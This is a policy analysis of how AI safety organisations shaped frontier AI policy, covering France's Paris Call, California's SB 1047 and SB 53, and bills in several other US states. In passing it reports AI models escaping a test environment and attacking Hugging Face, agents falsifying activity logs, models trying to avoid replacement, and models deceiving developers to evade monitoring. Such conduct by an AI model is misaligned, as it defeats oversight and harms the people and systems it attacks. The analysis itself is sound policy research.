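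The larger change came on 14 October 2026, when Macron devoted an entire defence council, the president's meeting with senior ministers and military chiefs, to AI. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, interpreted this as putting AI on the same level as nuclear weapons and space. But French companies' new security duties depended on a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly had not debated in full session nearly two years after the EU's deadline. Like Britain, France was paying more attention to AI without legislating.

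### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted about 50 people, in Paris and by video, to discuss the safety of advanced AI. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Brad Smith of Microsoft and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States did not sign the resulting declaration despite Bessent's participation, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

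The table compares the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) with the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The two lists of signatories differ because the declaration stayed open to new endorsements.

| | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone |
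| Companies | Ten: OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Cohere, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None listed |

The developers make the firmest promises. They commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to installing mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also agree to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements. A company that already lets the British institute test its models might not have to change anything.

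Governments promise less. They recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, and they commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories agree to work on a common framework for evaluating models, to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to share warnings about serious incidents. They also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this means little where no such standards exist.

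The Call contains no deadlines or penalties and sets no shared limit on acceptable risk. CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, complained that it was too weak, which seems fair. The Call is much closer to the Bletchley declaration than to California's SB 53, and on the scale of policy stages it counts as official attention. Still, the French government was now publicly naming misalignment and loss of control as risks to manage, a striking change for a country whose AI committee had compared such fears to earlier fears of electricity.

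### Did French safety groups cause the shift, or did events?

French safety organisations had some access by November 2026. SaferAI, a Paris safety group, endorsed the Call, as did Ifri, a French foreign policy institute. But the Élysée chose whom to invite. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes Macron inviting practitioners, researchers and industrialists under a programme called Global Tech Thinkers. A place at that meeting may therefore be as much a result of Macron's interest in AI safety as a cause of it.

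French groups could have caused the shift only if they reached senior officials before the defence council of 14 October. Dated records of meetings, together with a new headcount to compare with the 20 people of mid-2024, would be good evidence. CeSIA's position is hard to interpret. It is not on the Canadian list and it criticised the text, but an organisation can get a small part of what it asked for and still complain about the rest.

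The rival explanation is that AI itself had become more alarming. Besides Mythos, CEPA describes OpenAI models that escaped a test environment, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face runs a widely used library of AI models and later signed the Call. Breese mentions reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Macron gave this kind of reason himself. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that he wrote that AI was advancing very quickly and that, "as we have already seen", it posed real risks to collective security. His words are only weak evidence, because politicians tend to cite events no matter what persuaded them.

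Not every cyberattack belongs on this list. In October an attack disabled refrigeration at about 700 French shops, and the government blamed Iran. The attack may well have made ministers more worried about security in general, but Open Magazine does not report that the attackers used AI.

The timing of the changes is the best evidence that events caused them. Burnham and Macron both began giving AI risk much more attention within the same few months, although Britain had had a large safety community for years. Growth in French organisations would explain the change in France but not the one in Britain. Suppose the chance of such close timing is 0.6 if events moved both governments, and 0.2 if French groups moved France while Burnham, a new prime minister, took up the subject for his own reasons. The likelihood ratio is then 3 to 1, which would take someone from even odds to a 75 per cent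 probability for the first explanation. The ratio would be lower if new prime ministers often change priorities.

The other signatories support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Neither Bahrain nor Sierra Leone is known as a centre of AI safety work, yet both signed. However, they gave up little by signing and may have done so to please France. CEPA also reports new safety institutes in Germany, Brazil, Israel and China since the international network began in 2024, which suggests a broad trend that may have started before the 2026 incidents. Events also did not move every government to the same position, as the United States did not sign even though AI agents had attacked its own agencies.

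Events explain the timing of the Call better than its content. A government worried only about hacking would probably not have thought of protecting whistleblowers or shutting down models during internal use. Someone familiar with the safety debate must have influenced the text. That person could have come from a French organisation, an AI company, Bengio's LawZero or another government. The ten gaps that British MPs published nine days later cover many of the same subjects, so by then the ideas were no longer specific to French groups.

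The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version does not. This small difference is a trace of the drafting. Evidence of who wanted that word would be a better sign of influence than any list of guests.

France also didn't have to give up its industrial policy. Mistral signed the Call, and the text refers to preserving the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Less than a month later, eight European groups met in Paris and agreed to work together to "win the AI race", according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). The Call therefore doesn't show what the French government would do if safety conflicted with Mistral's interests.

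### How the result depends on the end date

Difference-in-differences subtracts France's change from Britain's. The table starts in early 2023, when both countries score 0. A country scores 1 for official attention once its president or prime minister makes severe AI risk the main subject of one of the government's own events or declarations. It would score 2 for introducing a frontier AI bill. Signing another government's declaration does not count. The table leaves out the EU AI Act because it compares what each national government chose to do. The last column adds a point for a working national institute.

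| End date | Britain | France | Estimate | Estimate with institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| December 2025 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| December 2026 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate depends on the dates compared. In a comparison ending in 2023, Britain's larger safety presence went with a gain of one or two stages, but a comparison ending in December 2026 shows no such link. Starting in December 2025 gives an estimate of −1, which would suggest that safety organisations held policy back, because France rose by a stage and Britain did not. If British ministers had introduced their promised bill in 2026, Britain would have scored 2 and the estimate in the bottom row would have been 1 in both columns. France's score is also debatable, because safety was one of five themes at the February 2025 summit, and giving France a point for this would make the 2025 estimate without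 the institutes 0.

The bottom row has a further problem, because France stops being a clean comparison once its own safety organisations may have influenced policy. Call their effect on the French score *U*. With the same symbols as before, the French change is *b* + *s* + *U*, so:

Estimate = *T* + (*a* − *b*) − *s* − *U*

If events alone would have brought both countries to stage 1 by December 2026, then *a* and *b* are 1, the other terms are 0 and the estimate is 0. If neither country would have moved without its safety organisations, then *a* and *b* are 0, *T* and *U* are 1, and the estimate is again 0. An estimate of 0 could therefore mean that safety organisations had no lasting effect in either country, or that they moved both countries a full stage.

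If events explain the French shift, the organisations in Britain could still have made a difference by drawing official attention about three years earlier, in 2023 rather than 2026, though it is uncertain whether they caused the British shift. An early start can have lasting value that the stages don't measure. A British government that first took up severe AI risk in autumn 2026 would not have had an institute ready to evaluate Mythos within a week.

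## Did AI safety organisations bring about California's frontier AI law?

In its final analysis of SB 53, the California Legislature (2025) listed Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action as the bill's "source". The first two are AI safety organisations, and the third is a progressive group that wanted a public computing cluster for researchers. No official document in Britain or France links safety organisations so closely to a decision.

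Safety organisations very probably helped put catastrophic risk on the California legislature's agenda, and they probably caused a law to pass at least a year earlier than it otherwise would have. They had less control over what the law required, which ended up close to what the leading AI companies said they were already doing.

### Two bills in two years

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety, Encode and Economic Security Project Action sponsored it. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored how people used them. He agreed that California could not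 wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence.

That month Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. It did not argue for or against any particular bill.

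Wiener already had a smaller bill under way, SB 53, which began as a measure on whistleblowers and the computing cluster. The Senate approved it in that form by 37 votes to 0. On 9 July, three weeks after the experts reported, Wiener announced amendments requiring the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, according to a press release from Encode AI (2025). Because the Senate voted before these amendments, its near-unanimous vote is not evidence of support for frontier regulation. An Assembly committee then strengthened the bill, but later amendments removed much of what it had added. The Assembly passed the final text by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

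The table compares three versions, using the July and September analyses by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53 after the July 2025 committee amendments | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
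| Safety plan | Adopt one before training and take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Publish one | Publish one and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Explain any decision to release | Summarise the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | Developer must disclose whether it can | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Yearly | Yearly from 2030 | None |
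| Updating the rules | A new state board | The Attorney General | The legislature, on advice from the Department of Technology |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, or 30 per cent for repeat offences | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

At least one change strengthened the bill. In July it defined a "catastrophic risk" as one of death or serious injury to more than 100 people, and by September that threshold had been lowered to 50. But the law that Newsom signed doesn't ban any releases, whereas SB 1047 would have banned some.

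### Who put catastrophic risk on the agenda?

Wiener seems to have come across the subject socially. The blog Astral Codex Ten cites a New York Times report that he got the idea at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology in 2023. The blogger adds that his own ex-girlfriend explained AI risk to a state senator in the senator's office, and heard a few months later that the senator was thinking hard about how to help. The blogger supported the bill, so he had a reason to credit his own side. He relied on anonymous supporters for most of the story and admits he knew little first-hand.

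Neither story involves a lobbyist. Wiener met members of a local community that worried about AI, and such a community can exist without any organisation. The sponsors mattered more once he was interested. The blogger credits them with much of the bill's "specifics and support", though he only guesses that the Center for AI Safety supplied technical expertise.

The committee's analysis of SB 53 is a less partisan sign of influence. Its staff twice quoted a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. They also cited experiments in which AI models tried to avoid being replaced, and the centre's statement on extinction. This shows that the people who brief legislators knew safety organisations' arguments. They may not have learned them from those organisations, because they also relied on the *International AI Safety Report*, which nearly 100 experts from 30 countries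 had prepared.

In September 2023, five months before SB 1047 was introduced, Newsom ordered state agencies to analyse the threats that AI posed to California's critical infrastructure. A state government might have worried about attacks on its power grid even if there were no safety organisations, but it is much less likely to have thought of a model evading its developer's control, which SB 53 lists as one route to catastrophe. Safety researchers had been warning about this for years, and few other groups that lobby in Sacramento had any reason to raise it.

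There is therefore good evidence that safety organisations and the community around them influenced the agenda. The evidence would be stronger if Wiener's office had published a record of when each sponsor first contacted him.

### Would California have passed a law without them?

Wiener might have written a frontier bill anyway. He is a prolific legislator, known for contentious bills on housing and public health, and he represents a city with many AI companies. Someone would probably have talked to him about AI eventually. But that person might have been more interested in jobs or deepfakes, and he might then have written a different bill.

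The legislature also regulates technology often. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) places SB 1047 in a long line of Californian policies on privacy, carbon emissions and other subjects that have influenced the rest of the country. This record helps explain why both bills passed by wide margins, but it does little to explain their subject, since the legislature could have chosen many other AI problems to regulate.

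A third explanation is that the expert report gave Newsom political cover. He had said he wanted evidence, and the report let him sign a frontier law without seeming to give in to the people whose bill he had vetoed. Li's role made the cover more convincing because she had publicly opposed SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten wrongly took her appointment as a sign that Newsom did not mean to regulate at all.

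The report resulted partly from the safety organisations' work, though, so it is a weak rival explanation for the law. Newsom convened the group after vetoing SB 1047, to answer the question the bill had raised. Treating the report as a separate cause would repeat the mistake of controlling for a minister's concern that lobbyists had created. Given his 2023 order, Newsom might have asked experts to study AI anyway, but probably not catastrophic risks from frontier models, and probably not that autumn.

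The best rival explanation is that SB 53 passed because it required little change from the companies it targeted. Anthropic supported the bill and told legislators that it would formalise practices Anthropic and many other developers already followed. Google, OpenAI and Meta had all made voluntary safety commitments. CSIS found that, through June 2026, the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

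But OpenAI and several trade associations opposed the law, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Low cost also explains why a bill could pass better than why anyone proposed it. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety work, but it wrote in support of a bill that others had drafted.

The two bills had the same Senate author and went to the same governor, and California had the same AI companies and an active safety community in both years. The presence of safety organisations therefore can't explain why the second bill succeeded where the first had failed. The obvious differences are that SB 53 demanded much less and that the governor's own experts had done preparatory work for it. Safety organisations may have been necessary for the law, but their presence was clearly not enough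 to produce it.

Without AI safety organisations, the chance that California would have passed a similar law by September 2025 was perhaps one in five, though this is only a judgement. A later law seems much more likely, because legislators would probably have responded to the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 even if nobody had lobbied them before. If so, the organisations' main achievement by December 2026 was that California had a law about nine months before the first serious incident.

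### Who decided what the law requires?

More than 50 groups had registered their support for SB 53 by September 2025, although Encode appears on the list three times under slightly different names. The supporters included labour unions, children's groups and at least ten AI safety organisations, among them the Future of Life Institute and Redwood Research. Nine business groups opposed the bill or demanded changes, and they still won most of the late changes. The committee's staff wrote that the author had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" by removing audits, reducing the penalty and dropping protection for contractors who report dangers. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), a local news report, also attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

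The expert report did not determine the law's content either. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes the law as largely adopting the experts' recommendations, but the committee's staff wrote, more carefully, that the bill incorporated some of them. The experts had stressed independent evaluation, but the audits were dropped from the bill. They had also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size, because small companies can build dangerous models, but the final bill raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Trade associations quoted the experts' caution in their letter against the bill, so both sides could cite the report in support of their position.

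Safety organisations' influence is easiest to see in the provisions that became law despite objections. In the same letter, the associations objected to special whistleblower rules for AI companies, summaries of internal risks every three months, the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and the $1 million penalty, but all four are in the law. They also go beyond voluntary practice, because a company that only promises to be open can stop at any time, and its employees have no special protection if they complain.

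This is only moderate evidence, because the experts advising the governor had also recommended whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Wiener may have kept those provisions because of their advice. Drafts showing who insisted on each clause in August 2025 would settle the question, but the public analyses don't identify who wrote each amendment.

The sponsors of SB 53 and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener both described the bill as writing existing commitments into law. They had an obvious reason to make it sound moderate while it was before the legislature, but the text supports their description. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) makes the same point more critically, saying that companies must describe what they do but don't have to prove that it works. The maximum fine is also small, at 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million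 threshold.

Safety organisations may also have influenced those existing commitments. Kohler and Klaus trace them to agreements that the White House brokered in 2023 and to the Seoul summit of 2024, which followed Bletchley. If safety organisations influenced those agreements, they also influenced the Californian law indirectly. But that influence would have been over companies and other governments, so counting organisations in California would not measure it.

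### Did SB 1047 organise its own opposition?

SB 1047 may have made later frontier bills harder to pass. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Newsom against it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, criticised it publicly. Astral Codex Ten also names Ron Conway, an investor who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a 2021 recall election and who apparently lobbied against the bill. The blogger thinks Newsom was repaying favours when he vetoed it. Conway's influence is only suspected, because this account comes from the losing side and the veto message gives other reasons.

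Leicht, in *AI Safety Politics after the SB-1047 Veto*, argued that the fight over the bill did lasting damage. Advocates had been able to present safety rules as common sense that few people opposed, but afterwards any legislator who took up the subject knew to expect a political fight with prepared opponents. Leicht also expected the veto to give governments elsewhere an excuse not to act. If even California, with its left-wing reputation and AI expertise, would not enact a supposedly minimal bill, less expert politicians might conclude that the case for safety was weak. Leicht also thought the veto had discredited thresholds based on computing power.

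SB 53 only partly bore out these predictions. The law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, and opposing votes in the Assembly fell from 15 to 7. The veto soon stopped being an excuse for inaction, since New York and Illinois later adopted similar laws. Leicht was closer to right about organised opposition, because business groups were ready in 2025 and obtained more than a dozen concessions. Some of them would have lobbied against any bill of this kind, so the 2024 fight is only partly to blame.

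The fight over SB 1047 also helped safety organisations by making the next bill, SB 53, look mild and by bringing them new allies. Anthropic's letter praised SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before, a comparison it could make only because SB 1047 had failed. Encode recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA in 2024, and writers in socialist magazines who had suspected safety advocates of helping technology companies saw them oppose several of the largest. The California Federation of Labor Unions and the service workers' union SEIU then supported SB 53.

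Whether SB 1047 was worth pursuing depends on what a more modest bill would have achieved in 2024. After the veto, the AI policy writer Dean Ball suggested that advocates should split SB 1047 into parts, such as transparency, audits and whistleblower protection. SB 53 largely took that approach. If the sponsors had started with it, they might have had a law a year earlier, perhaps with the audits intact. But without a veto to make up for, Newsom would have had less reason to convene the experts or to sign a bill. The evidence doesn't strongly favour either possibility.

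### How much has the law achieved?

Who deserves credit for SB 53 matters little if the law changed nothing. The fullest study of its first year is a Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). It describes the law as a way to generate evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the state uses what it learns to write better rules. It calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and notes that New York and Illinois have copied its approach. But it concludes that California must do more to ensure that the government learns of serious incidents and must strengthen the outside evaluation of models, which are two of the main things a law based on trusting and verifying needs to do.

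The people who wrote the study are well informed but not disinterested. Cuéllar co-led the governor's expert group and now works at Anthropic, and the lead writer, Scott Singer, helped write that group's report. Another author has joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and two more have moved to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. These connections might incline them to judge the law kindly, so their criticisms are more credible than their praise.

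The attack on Hugging Face showed how serious the gap in reporting was. About 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part, and some falsified their activity logs. Yet on 10 August 2026 an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

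One of the late concessions probably mattered here. In July 2025 the bill required developers to report any loss of control of a model that caused death, injury or damage to property. It also required a report when a model deceived its developer to escape monitoring, unless the developer was testing for that behaviour. By September the bill no longer counted damage to property, and it required a report of deception only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The July wording would arguably have covered the attack on both grounds. Business groups seem to have influenced what the state was entitled to know about the first major incident after the law passed.

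Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack too, and Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that it could have led to mandatory audits in time to help prevent such incidents. Both are defending their own bill, and Wiener was running for Congress at the time. The public learned about the attack because OpenAI disclosed it and let in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, who agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards had worked. Safety organisations were doing some of the checking that the audit requirement would have made compulsory, but voluntarily and on the company's terms.

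The law has still had some effect, because it gave the state a way to receive incident reports and gave legislators a standard they could judge inadequate. The first official summary of incidents is not due until 1 January 2027, so nobody outside the state government can yet say how many reports companies have made. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued within two months of the signing that transparency alone was insufficient. By August 2026, OpenAI itself was asking California to strengthen the law.

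Newsom then moved closer to SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed. In September he ordered officials to study compulsory verification and emergency shutdown. On 18 November his administration recommended state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order dangerous models shut down, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). It also proposed limits, absent from SB 1047, on AI that can design its own successors. None of these recommendations had become law by early December.

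The governor's office linked the proposals to recent cases of models escaping their test environments. Safety organisations had failed to persuade Newsom to accept audits or a shutdown rule in 2024, and failed again on audits in 2025. The incidents seem to have changed his mind within months. But his officials could draw on a bill that contained two of their main ideas and had already passed both houses.

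### Why California is a poor test on its own

California has most of the world's leading AI companies, as Newsom pointed out in his veto message. It also has an unusual concentration of safety organisations, including the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and several groups in Berkeley, and a legislature that readily regulates technology. If we compared California with a state that has none of these, we would find a large difference in policy, but we could not tell which of the three was responsible.

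The three are also closely connected. People in San Francisco held salons about AI partly because they worked on it, and Wiener could attend because he lived nearby. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have supported his congressional campaign with hundreds of thousands of dollars. Some may have given because they worry about catastrophic risk, and others because they trust him to regulate moderately. It is hard to say whether their money counts as influence by AI companies or by the safety community, and the same is true of Anthropic's support for SB 53.

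Counting the advocates in each place would not solve the problem. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, reports an estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time staff were working on AI safety and Californian legislation. The whole French AI safety community had about 20 people in mid-2024, although the two figures measure different things. If 15 people can help pass a law in California while 20 have little influence in Paris, the number of advocates probably matters less than where they work. Advocates had a receptive senator in California but faced a sceptical government committee in France.

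The case is therefore better evidence of how the organisations worked than of how much difference they made. They found a legislator, supplied him with arguments and allies, lost, and returned with a bill that the governor would sign. To learn whether they could do the same without an AI industry nearby, researchers need to study states where Encode and the Secure AI Project lobbied but few frontier developers had offices.

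## What happened when the same organisations worked in other US states?

Encode and the Secure AI Project backed frontier AI bills in at least seven states besides California in 2025 and 2026. The same small staffs, and often the same analyst, argued for similar bills before very different legislatures. This is the closest thing to a repeated trial of whether safety organisations change policy, because if outcomes differ between two of these states, differences in the organisations are unlikely to be the reason.

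Legislators in all seven states introduced a bill, but by early December 2026 only New York and Illinois had enacted one. The groups' support seems to have helped bills get a serious hearing, even in states with few AI developers, but other people decided whether the bills became law. It is much less certain that the groups prompted the bills, because they may have chosen to work in states where a legislator was already interested.

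The table covers the five states whose bills had either become law or clearly failed.

| State | Groups' lobbyists registered | Bill introduced | Main duties of large developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Unknown | First half of 2025 | Disclose safety measures; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Passed June 2025; signed late 2025; final text March 2026 |
| Illinois | Unknown | Related bills by early 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours; undergo yearly outside audits | Passed 110–0 and 52–5; signed July 2026 |
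| Utah | From October 2025 | January 2026 | Publish safety and child-protection plans; protect whistleblowers | Set aside in the House after a White House memo |
| Nebraska | Early January 2026 | 15 January 2026 | Publish similar plans; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Committee replaced the whole text; postponed indefinitely 17 April |
| Tennessee | Before the bill's introduction | 22 January 2026 | Publish safety plans and risk summaries; report incidents | Amended version passed the House 94–0; no Senate passage |

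### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Michigan Bipartisan Bill to Restrict Advanced AI Faces Gridlock* (2025). California's SB 53 had no rules for frontier AI until July, so New York's legislators couldn't have copied it when they voted. They may have borrowed from SB 1047, and the RAISE Act's final text took much of its wording from SB 53, but New York decided independently to pass a frontier AI bill.

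Encode claims on its website that it "formally sponsored" California's SB 53, but only that it "helped pass" New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Advocacy groups have reason to exaggerate their role, so the smaller claim about New York is fairly believable. But helping to pass a bill could mean anything from drafting clauses to sending a letter, so New York is weak evidence of the groups' influence, even though the bill became law.

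The evidence from Illinois is better. Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, a local news report, describes Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project as one of the advocates who helped shape SB 315. Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law follows the definitions and thresholds of the Californian and New York laws but adds the audits and stronger internal whistleblower channels. It also stops local governments from regulating AI. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate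 Frontier AI*.

A milder rival bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided that they published a safety protocol and met other conditions. Developers would presumably have found that bill easier, so the legislature's choice of SB 315 is some evidence that SB 315's supporters affected its content.

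But the safety organisations' support can't explain why audits survived in Illinois after failing in California, because the Secure AI Project backed both bills. The difference was the companies' position, since OpenAI opposed California's SB 53 but supported Illinois's SB 315. Its representative told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the three states could lead by adopting aligned rules, which would help create a national direction. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without established standards, but it lacked the support of the largest developers.

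The bill's supporters also had recent events to cite. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, pointed to a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired, an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public. California legislators had no similar set of events to cite in 2025.

### Three bills in Republican states

In Utah, Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project registered as a lobbyist about three months before Representative Doug Fiefia introduced HB 286. Axios reported in *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* that White House officials then spoke to Fiefia several times over about two weeks and offered no changes that would have made the bill acceptable to them. They sent a memo to the state Senate majority leader, although the bill was still in the House. After the House set the bill aside, Utah Public Radio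 reported that Speaker Mike Schultz said legislators would keep studying it and that he understood the administration's concerns.

Nebraska's LB 1083 was one of the more detailed bills. It would have required developers to set thresholds for catastrophic risk, use outside assessors, secure unreleased model weights against theft and send the attorney general a confidential risk summary every three months, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026). Developers would have had 24 hours to report an incident that threatened imminent death or serious injury, and faced fines of up to $1 million. At the hearing on 9 February, eight people spoke for the bill and nobody spoke against it. The supporters included Doris, Senator Storer and representatives of the attorney general and the Nebraska Catholic Conference. Ten days later Storer made it her priority bill for the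 session, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026).

The committee then advanced the bill by seven votes to none, but its amendment replaced the entire text of LB 1083 with another senator's proposal on chatbots with human-like features, so the vote was not a clear success for the groups. The legislature never passed the amended bill. Governor Jim Pillen signed a separate chatbot safety law on the day the legislature postponed the bill, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

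Something similar happened in Tennessee, though accounts of the amendments differ. Senator Ken Yager told a committee on 24 March that his bill was "dear to my heart" because it protected children. Two weeks later he backed an amendment that removed its rules for frontier models, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. StateScoop reported in mid-April that the bill still covered frontier developers, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue, and that it required public summaries instead of full internal disclosures. Doris told the state's AI advisory council that the text included feedback from the White House.

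Both descriptions may be accurate, because senators filed five amendments between 30 March and 14 April, according to BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026). Neither version became law. The Senate sent its bill back to committee on 15 April, where it died. The next day the House passed its own version without opposition. The Senate received that version on 20 April, the last action LegiScan records. By then the legislature had approved a separate chatbot bill and was waiting for the governor to sign it.

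Votes are therefore a misleading measure of success. Nebraska's 7–0 vote was to remove the frontier rules, and Tennessee's 94–0 vote followed three House amendments, so it doesn't show how many representatives wanted such rules. Open opposition was not a reliable guide either. The trade association NetChoice strongly opposed Tennessee's bill in a letter to senators (Bos, 2026, *Tennessee SB 2171/HB 1898*) and nobody testified against Nebraska's, yet both bills lost some or all of their frontier provisions.

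Combining frontier rules with child protection probably helped the groups win sponsors and sympathetic witnesses, including the parents' group Mothers Against Media Addiction in Nebraska. But legislators could also easily keep the popular child-protection rules and drop the rest. Nebraska and Tennessee both approved chatbot measures in the same session that their frontier bills failed.

### The White House and Republican legislators

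The Trump administration tried to override state AI laws through Congress, issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge them, and put direct pressure on Republican allies. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* names Utah and Florida as targets of that pressure. The administration also threatened to withhold federal money. In Missouri, the possible loss of $900 million for broadband hindered a broad bill on AI liability. The executive order exempts child safety, which helps explain why chatbot bills survived in states where frontier AI bills did not.

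Most of the evidence from before the White House intervened suggests that Republican legislators did not object to frontier regulation. Fifteen of the 16 sponsors of Tennessee's House bill were Republicans, and three House committees approved it in March with no votes against. In Illinois, every House Republican who voted on SB 315 voted for it. Republican control seems to have mattered mainly because it gave a Republican president influence over the legislature. Without pressure from the White House, Tennessee might well have enacted a frontier law in 2026.

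If so, the three defeats are weaker evidence that the organisations lack influence than a simple count suggests. A lobbyist who persuades a legislature has had some effect on it, even if the president's opposition then prevails. In a difference-in-differences comparison, the White House would have lowered Republican states' scores for reasons unrelated to the safety organisations, making the organisations look less effective there than they were.

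The White House explanation is strongest for Utah, where there is a memo and the House set the bill aside within days. It is weaker for Nebraska, where the committee may have preferred the other senator's proposal, although MultiState lists the state among those whose bills stalled or changed after federal pressure.

The organisations probably didn't provoke the White House by drawing attention to Utah's bill. Encode's text messages attacked an "unelected White House bureaucrat" for opposing the bill, so they must have been sent after that opposition began. Encode's poll came out within days of the bill's introduction and could have attracted attention. But the administration was already trying to stop state AI laws, and would very likely have noticed one in a state run by its own party without the poll.

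### What did the groups spend?

Most of what is known about the groups' spending comes from two articles in the *Washington Examiner*, a conservative newspaper. Both present the bills as a project of the left, and one treats employees' pronouns as evidence of their politics. The reporting is still useful because the newspaper took its figures and registration dates from public records, and the details that also appear in official sources, such as the date Nebraska's bill was introduced, match.

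In Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project hired the same law firm within days of each other, and together spent nearly $50,000 by mid-March. They also appear to have shared a firm in Tennessee, where they ran a campaign called Tennesseans for AI Safety and promoted a poll they had commissioned, the Washington Examiner reported. In Utah, the Secure AI Project hired Greg Curtis, a former Republican Speaker of the state House, and helped Encode pay for polling. The cost of the polls and text messages is unknown.

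Encode also gave $10,000 to Fiefia's state Senate campaign on 14 January 2026, shortly before he introduced HB 286, according to the Washington Examiner. The timing is only weak evidence that the donation bought the bill, because a bill of that kind takes more than a few days to prepare and donors often support politicians who already agree with them. A donation made before Fiefia had shown any interest in the subject would be much stronger evidence.

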